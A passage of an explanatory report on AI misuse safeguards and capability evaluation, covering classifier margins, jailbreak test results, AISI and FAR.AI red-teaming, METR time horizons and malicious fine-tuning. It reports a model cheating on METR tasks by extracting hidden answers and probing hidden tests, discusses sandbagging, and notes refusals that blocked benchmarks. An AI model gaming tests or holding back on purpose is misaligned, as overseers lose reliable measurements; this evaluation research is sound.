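A developer can also block a wide band of requests that are probably innocent. A classifier in effect scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

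In a made-up example, users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At one setting, the classifier blocks 1 percent of the innocent requests and misses 10 of the harmful ones. At a stricter setting, it blocks 5 percent and misses 1. The stricter setting cuts the misses by a factor of ten but blocks about 40,000 more innocent requests.

The margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches only requests that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak gets a specific harmful behaviour from the model, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and expects many minor ones.

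Much of the burden of blocking falls on innocent users. The classifier that Anthropic added after a report from Amazon researchers also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their benchmark prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, this happened every time. How wide a safety margin is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the blocked capability is and how much legitimate work it supports.

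Another reason partial blocking can work, according to OpenAI, is that serious harm usually takes many steps. A cyberattack with a model's help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and OpenAI argues that the effort required rises exponentially with the number of exchanges if each needs its own jailbreak. This is true if one failure ends the attack. Even with a 95 percent chance of getting through each time, an attacker would complete 100 steps only about 0.6 percent of the time. But if the attacker can retry every failed step, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of steps. At a 5 percent chance per attempt, 100 steps would take about 2,000 attempts. The argument is therefore much stronger when OpenAI also closes the accounts of people who keep triggering the safeguards.

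### How repeated attempts add up

A safeguard that nearly always works can still fail against someone who tries often enough. For independent attempts, the formula $1 - (1 - p)^k$ from the first section gives these chances of at least one success:

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

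If each attempt is ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Needing 10,000 attempts would probably deter somebody typing by hand, but may not deter somebody with an automated script. Misuse also becomes rarer overall. If 10,000 people each try once, lowering the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 reduces the expected number of successes from about 10 to 1.

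If OpenAI or another host closed an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt would succeed on about 2 percent of accounts. The attacker would need 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, because a safeguard that blocks one wording tends to block similar ones. Suppose that on nine out of ten harmful tasks the safeguard never fails, and on the tenth each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.1 percent. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen task succeeds only about 10 percent of the time instead of 63, because success is almost certain on the weak task and impossible on the others. A developer who measures only the average can't tell this case from one where every attempt at every task has a 0.1 percent chance.

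Correlation also makes the first success more valuable. If an attacker needs 50 harmful answers and each attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, getting them takes about 50,000 attempts. If a wording that has worked once keeps working, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to find it and then 49 more. This is why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so their chance of success may rise as they keep trying. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. If the developer detects the attempts, it can learn from them too and change the safeguard.

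### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A developer might test a few thousand requests and then receive millions. If a failure happens once in 100,000 requests, the tests will probably miss it, but users will run into it repeatedly.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that a model would give a particular harmful output to each test query, even when that probability is tiny, rather than recording only whether the model failed. The researchers then measure how quickly queries become rarer as this probability rises, and extrapolate from that trend.

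Suppose that 1 query in 10 has a harmful-output probability above 10⁻⁸, 1 in 100 has one above 10⁻⁴, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻². Each time queries become ten times rarer, the exponent halves. If this pattern continues, about 1 query in 10,000 will have a probability above 10⁻¹, or 10 percent. An evaluator could make that forecast from 1,000 queries without having seen any with a probability that high.

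The researchers found that they could forecast how often such queries would appear in deployment when none had appeared in the evaluation. They mostly tested this on telling keywords, because the probability of any complete output is usually too small. The forecasts depended heavily on the choice of curve. A log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, moderately underestimated the extreme values and therefore severely underestimated how often bad queries would occur.

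OpenAI forecasts ordinary use differently. It took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, replaced the last answer with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had an automated system label the results. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with real use, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more in the rarer categories.

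Both methods assume that future requests will resemble the sampled ones. This is reasonable for ordinary users, whose behaviour changes slowly, but much less so for an attacker who is looking for the worst query and may find it long before ordinary users would.

### Two tests of the same model with opposite results

Timm and colleagues tested four leading models in July 2026 by combining known jailbreak methods. Their 67 building blocks could form more than 100 million different attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

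The researchers tried the attacks on harmful requests in five areas: biology, chemistry, explosives, cybersecurity, and radiological and nuclear threats. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in an area and then on half of another 24. The researchers then tested the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests for that area and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent.

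| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The cost estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and searches at random, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. For the two models that withstood the attacks, the estimate is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $24 for Grok in cybersecurity, its weakest area.

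These results are strong evidence that blocking can work on prompts the developers never listed. All four models faced the same attacks, and none of the attacks worked reliably against two companies' safeguards. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive and one of the researchers, was until recently fairly pessimistic about such defences. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes him as now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse.

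Zero successes in 1,000 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all the possible random attacks would work. The chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is $(1 - q)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

The evaluator can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 0.3 percent of attacks of this kind are universal jailbreaks. But 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000, so there could still be hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks that the sample missed.

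The limit also applies only to random draws. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert attacks were universal, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones, so an attacker's skill in choosing matters a lot. Reassuringly, the 500 expert attacks also failed on the two stronger models, but because a tester picked them by hand, they can't provide a statistical limit for experts in general.

The automated scoring may have missed some jailbreaks too. When the researchers compared it with human judgements of 600 responses, they found that it had missed 23.6 percent of the successful responses. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent, below the 75 percent needed to count as a jailbreak. The researchers accept that there may have been more jailbreaks than they found. They also didn't check whether the answers were accurate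 or would help an attacker.

The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. OpenAI reports that the testers often needed only hours. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, and the model seemed to keep its full ability on public cybersecurity benchmarks.

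AISI's testers had help that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the monitor that decides what to block, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An attacker who sees only a refusal has to guess which safeguard caused it and how close the attempt came to succeeding. AISI's results show that GPT-5.6 Sol had serious weaknesses, but what took AISI a few hours may take an outsider much longer, and nobody has measured how much longer.

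The two tests also covered different versions of the safeguards. Before releasing the model, OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, and FAR.AI's results date from the week after the release. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

Tests of GPT-5.5 had produced the same contrast. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI supplied. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak in that model. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Together, the results suggest that good safeguards can stop attackers who recombine known methods, but that skilled testers with inside information can still get through.

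OpenAI tested its safeguards against the best universal jailbreak found by its own automated search, which used computing equivalent to 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when using the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the initial safeguards on, the model solved 10.0 percent using the same jailbreak, and after OpenAI improved them it solved none. That last result covers only one attack, and OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model.

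Fixes don't always spread to neighbouring subjects either. Expert attacks found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

### Where blocking achieves little

Blocking phrasings achieves least with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifiers and train away its refusals. That person also has no account for a company to close, so they can make ten thousand attempts and pay only for the computing.

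Open-weight models also limit how long blocking a hosted model is useful. In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays this size, a company that successfully blocks a new cyber capability may keep it from attackers for only about half a year before they can download a similar model that the block doesn't affect. Defenders can use that time to fix vulnerabilities. The gap may differ in biology or chemistry.

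An attacker can also switch to another hosted model with weaker safeguards. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists refused by one model could look for another that helps them. An attacker with access to several models can reach the highest level that any of them offers. Suppose model A could reach 82 out of 100 on a harmful task but its safeguards hold attackers to 40, while model B has weak safeguards and lets them reach 75. If serious damage requires a score of 60, attackers will use model B, and model A's safeguards do little to prevent the damage. If it requires 80, model B isn't good enough, and model A's safeguards stop the attack.

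A company's safeguards therefore matter most for capabilities that its model has and weakly guarded models lack. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If so, blocking that help prevents harm that the attacker couldn't cause by switching models, until a less protected model catches up. Switching also has risks for the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that someone who tries several models may settle for something less severe, or attract enough attention for security staff to catch them.

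## Measuring from below: drawing out as much capability as the evaluator can

How much harm a successful jailbreak could do depends on the ceiling, which nobody can read off a model's weights. Evaluators approach it from below, by getting the model to perform as well as they can on a set of tasks. As the first section explained, the best result they find is only a lower bound on the model's capability:

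$$C(W, R) \;\ge\; \max_{e \,\in\, \text{methods tried}} P(W, e).$$

Trying another elicitation method can raise the highest score found so far but never lower it. The search has no natural end because people keep inventing methods, and the best one for a given model may be invented only after the evaluator has tested that model. This kind of testing can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but it can't show that a model is safe without further argument.

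### When a score is too high to be a lower bound

The inequality applies to the model's true performance with each method, but a measured score can be higher than that by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries ten methods on the same 100 tasks, and with each method the model would solve half of such tasks in the long run. The best of the ten scores will typically be about 58, and an evaluator who reports it overstates what the model can do.

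METR (2026) ran into this problem in July with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR had AI agents try to improve on an existing record and tracked each agent's best time so far. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR reran the final versions of their code, they were no faster than the starting point. Training times vary from run to run, and the agents had picked out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements.

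A score can also be too high because the model saw the answers in training or cheated. An evaluator can guard against luck by choosing the elicitation method on one set of tasks and measuring performance on another.

### From practice tasks to a final score

METR (2024) builds its elicitation guidelines around this division. The evaluator experiments freely on practice tasks, which METR calls the dev set, and leaves the test set alone until the end. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. Its later evaluations follow the same outline, which has roughly these steps:

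1. Start with a model that tries to do the task. For dangerous tasks this is ideally a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training. At a minimum, METR wants the model to have had basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools.
2. Give it a working environment. The model needs room to reason, a command line whose output it can see, and a way to manage tasks too long for it to hold in view at once. If several versions of the model or its scaffolding are available, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.
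3. Allow plenty of attempts and computing time. METR now runs each test task six times and afterwards checks whether the model had a large enough budget of *tokens*, the words and parts of words that it reads and writes.
4. Read the failed attempts on the practice tasks, fix their causes where possible, and try again.
5. When further fixes stop paying off, run the test set and report the result along with an explanation of the remaining failures.

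How the evaluator treats a failure depends on its cause. METR distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it, even during the final test, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but leave it as a failure in the final test |
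| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either fix it whenever it appears, or work on it in practice and then leave it |

A failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps erring in the same direction. A small amount of training or a change to the tools should fix it on almost any task. Classifying failures takes judgement, and METR acknowledges that mistakes can make the result too high or too low. If an evaluator mistakes a real failure for a spurious one and counts it as a success, the final score is no longer a lower bound.

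Under the stopping rule, the evaluator must first deal with every spurious failure on the practice tasks. They may then stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure, or the five biggest causes if new types keep emerging. The second option keeps the work manageable, since METR hoped a small experienced team could finish within a month, but it also lets the evaluator stop while fixable failures are still turning up.

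For this reason, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score, which tests the declaration much better than asking the first team how hard it tried. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, whose full capability the evaluator already knows.

Evaluators increasingly share the software for this work. In January, METR (2026) moved its testing to Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI developed. According to *Frontier Lag*, AISI treats a benchmark result as a snapshot, meaningful only alongside results from other models and elicitation methods.

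### Counting refusals separately

If the evaluator has only the public version of a model, refusals can hide much of what it knows. Suppose it refuses 60 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer gives a score of 30 percent. Leaving the refusals out gives 75 percent, but the refused questions may be harder. Without further assumptions, the evaluator knows only that the model could answer between 30 and 90 of the questions correctly. A helpful-only version would narrow this range by attempting the 60 refused questions.

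Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured knowledge and refusal separately for twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, pressed the models over several turns to see whether they would give way, and scored how usable any harmful answers were. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted. Models that resisted strongly did not give less usable answers when they complied, so a high refusal rate was little guide to what an attacker would get after breaking through.

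The study also separated refusals by the model from requests that a filter around it silently dropped. In one case, the filter dropped 78.6 percent of requests. An evaluator who recorded those empty replies as wrong answers would be measuring the filter rather than the model. The scores for usable answers call for some caution, because the AI judge scored harmful answers about 18 points higher out of 100 than human experts did. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models.

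### Why a plateau is weak evidence of a maximum

An evaluator's results often level off after several rounds of improvement, when the next prompt adds only a point or two and doubling the token budget adds nothing. Often this plateau reflects the limit of the current approach rather than the limit of the model.

In an early experiment, METR (2024) gave several agents up to 500,000 tokens for each of 195 tasks in areas such as programming, web research and estimation. The agents' performance had levelled off by the end of that budget, but at very different success rates. With the original pre-trained GPT-4, the agent solved about 5 percent of the tasks. With the June 2023 release, which had the same pre-training but further training by OpenAI, it solved about 30 percent. Better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step raised this to 38 percent. An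 evaluator who tested only the original version could have seen its performance flatten near 5 percent and missed most of what a little more training would bring out.

The budget at which agents stop improving can also change from one generation to the next. METR points out that its usual tests don't fully specify how many tokens or other resources an agent may use. This matters a lot if the agent is still improving after spending as much as a person would cost, but little if it stops improving while still much cheaper.

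METR's NanoGPT experiment measured improvement against money spent. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget below which an agent achieves more improvement than a human expert, and above which it achieves less. METR estimated that each 1 percent improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. After runs costing more than $10,000 in total, it estimated the agents' horizons at between zero and $3,000. METR thought its setup was inefficient, but that a better one would mostly reduce the cost of the same gains and probably wouldn't increase the largest speed-up.

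That is better evidence of a limit than a plateau at one fixed budget, because the researchers spent well past the point where the agents stopped being good value and considered what a better setup would change. But the agents worked alone, and METR notes that a person and an agent together may do considerably better than either alone. An attacker would normally be working with the model, so an unaided agent can plateau well below what the two could do together, even when the evaluator has spent generously.

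A plateau is more convincing when several independent teams reach it with different approaches. Five variations on one prompt that all score about 60 percent are little better as evidence than one. But if one team retrained the model, another built new tools for it and a third worked alongside the model, and all three ended near 60 percent, an attacker would need an idea that none of them had to score much higher.

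### How large the gap has been

Evaluators can measure the elicitation gap only after somebody has found a better method. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's further training raised performance on the test tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as METR's best agent gained when the researchers upgraded its model by a generation, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own additions raised performance by another 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

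METR reported that elicitation and the model version made comparable differences, though *Frontier Lag* cites it for the stronger claim that elicitation made much more difference. About three-quarters of the gain from elicitation came from the developer's training. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve a model that has already had competent training for this type of work.

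The result is a rough guide. METR had partly chosen tasks that its agents could sometimes solve, which may exaggerate differences between the agents, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4. On the other hand, it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's limited service and left many obvious techniques untried. Dangerous tasks may also leave more room for improvement, because developers have had less reason to train their models for them.

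Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimated in 2023 that some changes made after training improved models as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing in training would, at less than 1 percent of the cost. Developers now build many such improvements into their products, so an evaluator can't simply add the 2023 figure to a 2026 result.

Small weaknesses in a test can compound. *Frontier Lag* considers a test with nine settings, such as the tools, prompt and reasoning mode, each of which retains part of the model's performance. If each retains 95 percent and the effects multiply, the test shows 0.95⁹, or 63 percent, of what the model can do. If each retains 90 percent, it shows 39 percent. In practice the settings interact, and a good choice of one can compensate for a poor choice of another, so these figures only illustrate the risk.

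### What academic papers leave out

Most people learn what AI can do from published tests, which often use weaker models and leave their settings unreported. *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised in September) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. For each paper, it compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

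The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers didn't say when they had run their tests, so the researchers had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways too, so the true typical gap is uncertain, but the median model was behind in both cases.

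The reporting of methods was poor. Only 21.2 percent of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, reported whether that feature was on. Yet an estimated 52.5 percent of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A policymaker who reads that "AI cannot plan this experiment" may be reading a lower bound for an old model tested with its reasoning turned off.

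The audit doesn't show that such papers reached the wrong conclusions, since nobody repeated their tests with better models. It also relied on an AI model to read and classify the papers. The gap it describes is mostly about which model researchers chose, whereas the elicitation gap is about how much capability they drew out of that model. A reader who wants to use a negative result as evidence of safety needs to check both the choice of model and the elicitation.

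### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure reports capability as a length of time. For each task, its researchers estimate how long a human expert would need, usually by paying skilled people to do it. They then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the *50% time horizon*, the length at which the model should succeed half the time. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one.

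The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people. A model also does not have an even chance of success on every task of that length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a long horizon is not direct evidence of skill in biology.

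### A yardstick that is too short

A model can become too capable for a test suite to measure reliably. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. If a model solved three of five such tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. A single faulty task could therefore change the estimate substantially, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

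METR had anticipated the problem. In January it had increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but in February METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". In 2024 it had considered it "fairly unlikely" that models would too soon outgrow an earlier suite, which had tasks of up to a week. The longest tasks are the most useful for testing a strong model, but also the most expensive to write and to have people complete.

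METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests. The estimate of the model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores attempts that involved cheating.

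| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. But most of that estimate comes from attempts in which the model cheated. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

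The usual rule gives the most defensible lower bound because it counts only work that the model did properly, but that bound may be far below what the model can do. A model that takes a shortcut might still be able to solve the task honestly, and METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. The shortcuts also took some skill at finding security flaws, which would matter in a cybersecurity evaluation even though these tasks weren't designed to measure it.

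METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the general trend and other benchmark results to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results, so the conclusion depends partly on evidence from the company whose model was being tested.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Even within the range of the tasks, difficulty for AI models doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

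The human times are also uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who tried and failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, but someone deciding whether a particular model is safe needs that model's horizon.

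METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks extend the range of capability that evaluators can measure, but open-ended tasks need human graders, which makes thorough elicitation slower and more expensive.

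Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what models do in real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which models handle much shorter tasks, and task length has grown more slowly, than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do any two-day job. A benchmark score is a lower bound only for tasks like those in the benchmark, and a messy real attack may be harder. But data from everyday work also depend on how employees used the models, so they don't set an upper limit on what a determined attacker could get from them.

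### When the model holds back

A model may underperform on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. A developer could have trained it to fail certain tests, or the model could recognise a test and hold back because of something it learned in training. METR gives the first possibility as one reason for active elicitation, since a model adjusted to fail specific tasks may still have most of the relevant skill.

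The lower bound remains true in such a case, but it may be nearly useless. Suppose a model could solve 80 percent of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately solves only 30 percent. The evaluator can still correctly report that its capability is at least 30 percent. If the model holds back regardless of the prompt or tools, every method will score about 30 percent. Repeated attempts won't help much either, because the failures aren't random. The results will look like a plateau, and the stopping rule will end the search while most of the model's skill is still hidden.

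Some patterns in a model's results can reveal sandbagging. Success should normally fall as tasks get harder, so METR treats poor results on easy tasks as a warning that elicitation has gone wrong. An evaluator can also compare dangerous tasks with harmless ones that need similar skills. A model that is excellent at ordinary chemistry but fails elementary questions about toxic compounds is probably refusing, suppressing what it knows or pretending not to know. A model that held back evenly across related subjects would be harder to detect.

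The model's written reasoning may help too. OpenAI gave METR access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version of the model. METR observed that the model was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Recognising a test is different from underperforming on it, and the cheating that METR reported was aimed at scoring higher. METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggests OpenAI would have noticed more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, which METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing could not rule out.

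An evaluator who suspects sandbagging can train the model on the task instead of relying on its cooperation. Experiments with password-locked models have shown that this often recovers skills that prompting doesn't. But training requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, which outside evaluators don't always get.

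## Estimating from above: training the model to do its worst

Retraining a model on a dangerous task can bring out skills it was holding back, and it can also teach new ones. An evaluator can use both effects to estimate an upper limit on how dangerous an attacker could make the model. The evaluator trains the model to be as harmful as possible, using more skill, data and computing power than the expected attacker would have, and then tests it. If the model is still not seriously dangerous, a weaker attacker should also fail to make it so. OpenAI calls this method *malicious fine-tuning*. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, take the reasoning behind such tests from engineering, where buildings are designed to hold several times the expected load.

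### Why this gives only a working upper bound

Write $R_{\text{att}}$ for the attacker's resources and $R_{\text{eval}}$ for the evaluator's. If the evaluator can do everything the attacker can, then

$$C(W, R_{\text{att}}) \le C(W, R_{\text{eval}}).$$

But the evaluator observes only $P(W, e^*)$, the result of the one training method $e^*$ that they carried out, not $C(W, R_{\text{eval}})$, the best result those resources could produce. Both the evaluator's result and the attacker's best result are at most $C(W, R_{\text{eval}})$, but this bound doesn't determine which of the two is higher.

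Suppose an evaluator has the resources to train a model to a score of 70 but only gets it to 62. That 62 is a valid upper bound on what an attacker could achieve if the attacker could reach at most 55, but not if the attacker could find a better method and reach 66. The estimate depends on the assumption that the evaluator's advantage in resources outweighs whatever capability its training missed. This assumption is more believable when the advantage is large and when other teams have tried and failed to get a higher score.

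### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that reason before they answer. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a near-final version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They objected that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would modify it first.

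The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect data on harmful subjects and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training software, and they think assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice would have.

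The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version to do better in biology, using a web browser and expert material, and another to do better in cybersecurity.

The researchers compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High" capability. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful additional help in creating a known biological threat. Four internal tests covered biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has more detail on the expert scores.

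| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that usually require hands-on experience | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, one point above o3 |
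| ProtocolQA | The error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a higher standard | Below both expert scores and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | The error in a procedure that is not available online | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts and o3 |

On the first test, Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it refused the questions, while the retrained version did better than the experts. This shows why the researchers didn't rely on the released model. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The retrained model's remaining weakness was finding errors in laboratory procedures, where it still scored below the experts even after training aimed at this skill.

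The training achieved little in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 easier or unclassified capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text, and tested it on professional ones. Its score rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and was 3 percentage points below o3's. In five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded unaided.

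Wallace and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small gain. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little, since the model didn't try it in 74 percent of attempts and found something helpful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in the general skills needed to avoid them.

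### Where more computing time did not help

An attacker could also run the retrained model for longer or more often. On the Tacit Knowledge questions, the researchers had many copies of the model answer independently and took the most common answer. Adding more copies did not raise the score. In cybersecurity, they had the model choose the best of several actions at each step, and separately trained it on successful solutions from another model. Neither method raised the score by more than four points.

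Repeating a whole challenge until one attempt works helps more, but slowly. The researchers fitted the success rates to a variant of the earlier formula for repeated attempts,

$$\text{chance of at least one success in } k \text{ attempts} = 1 - (1 - p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

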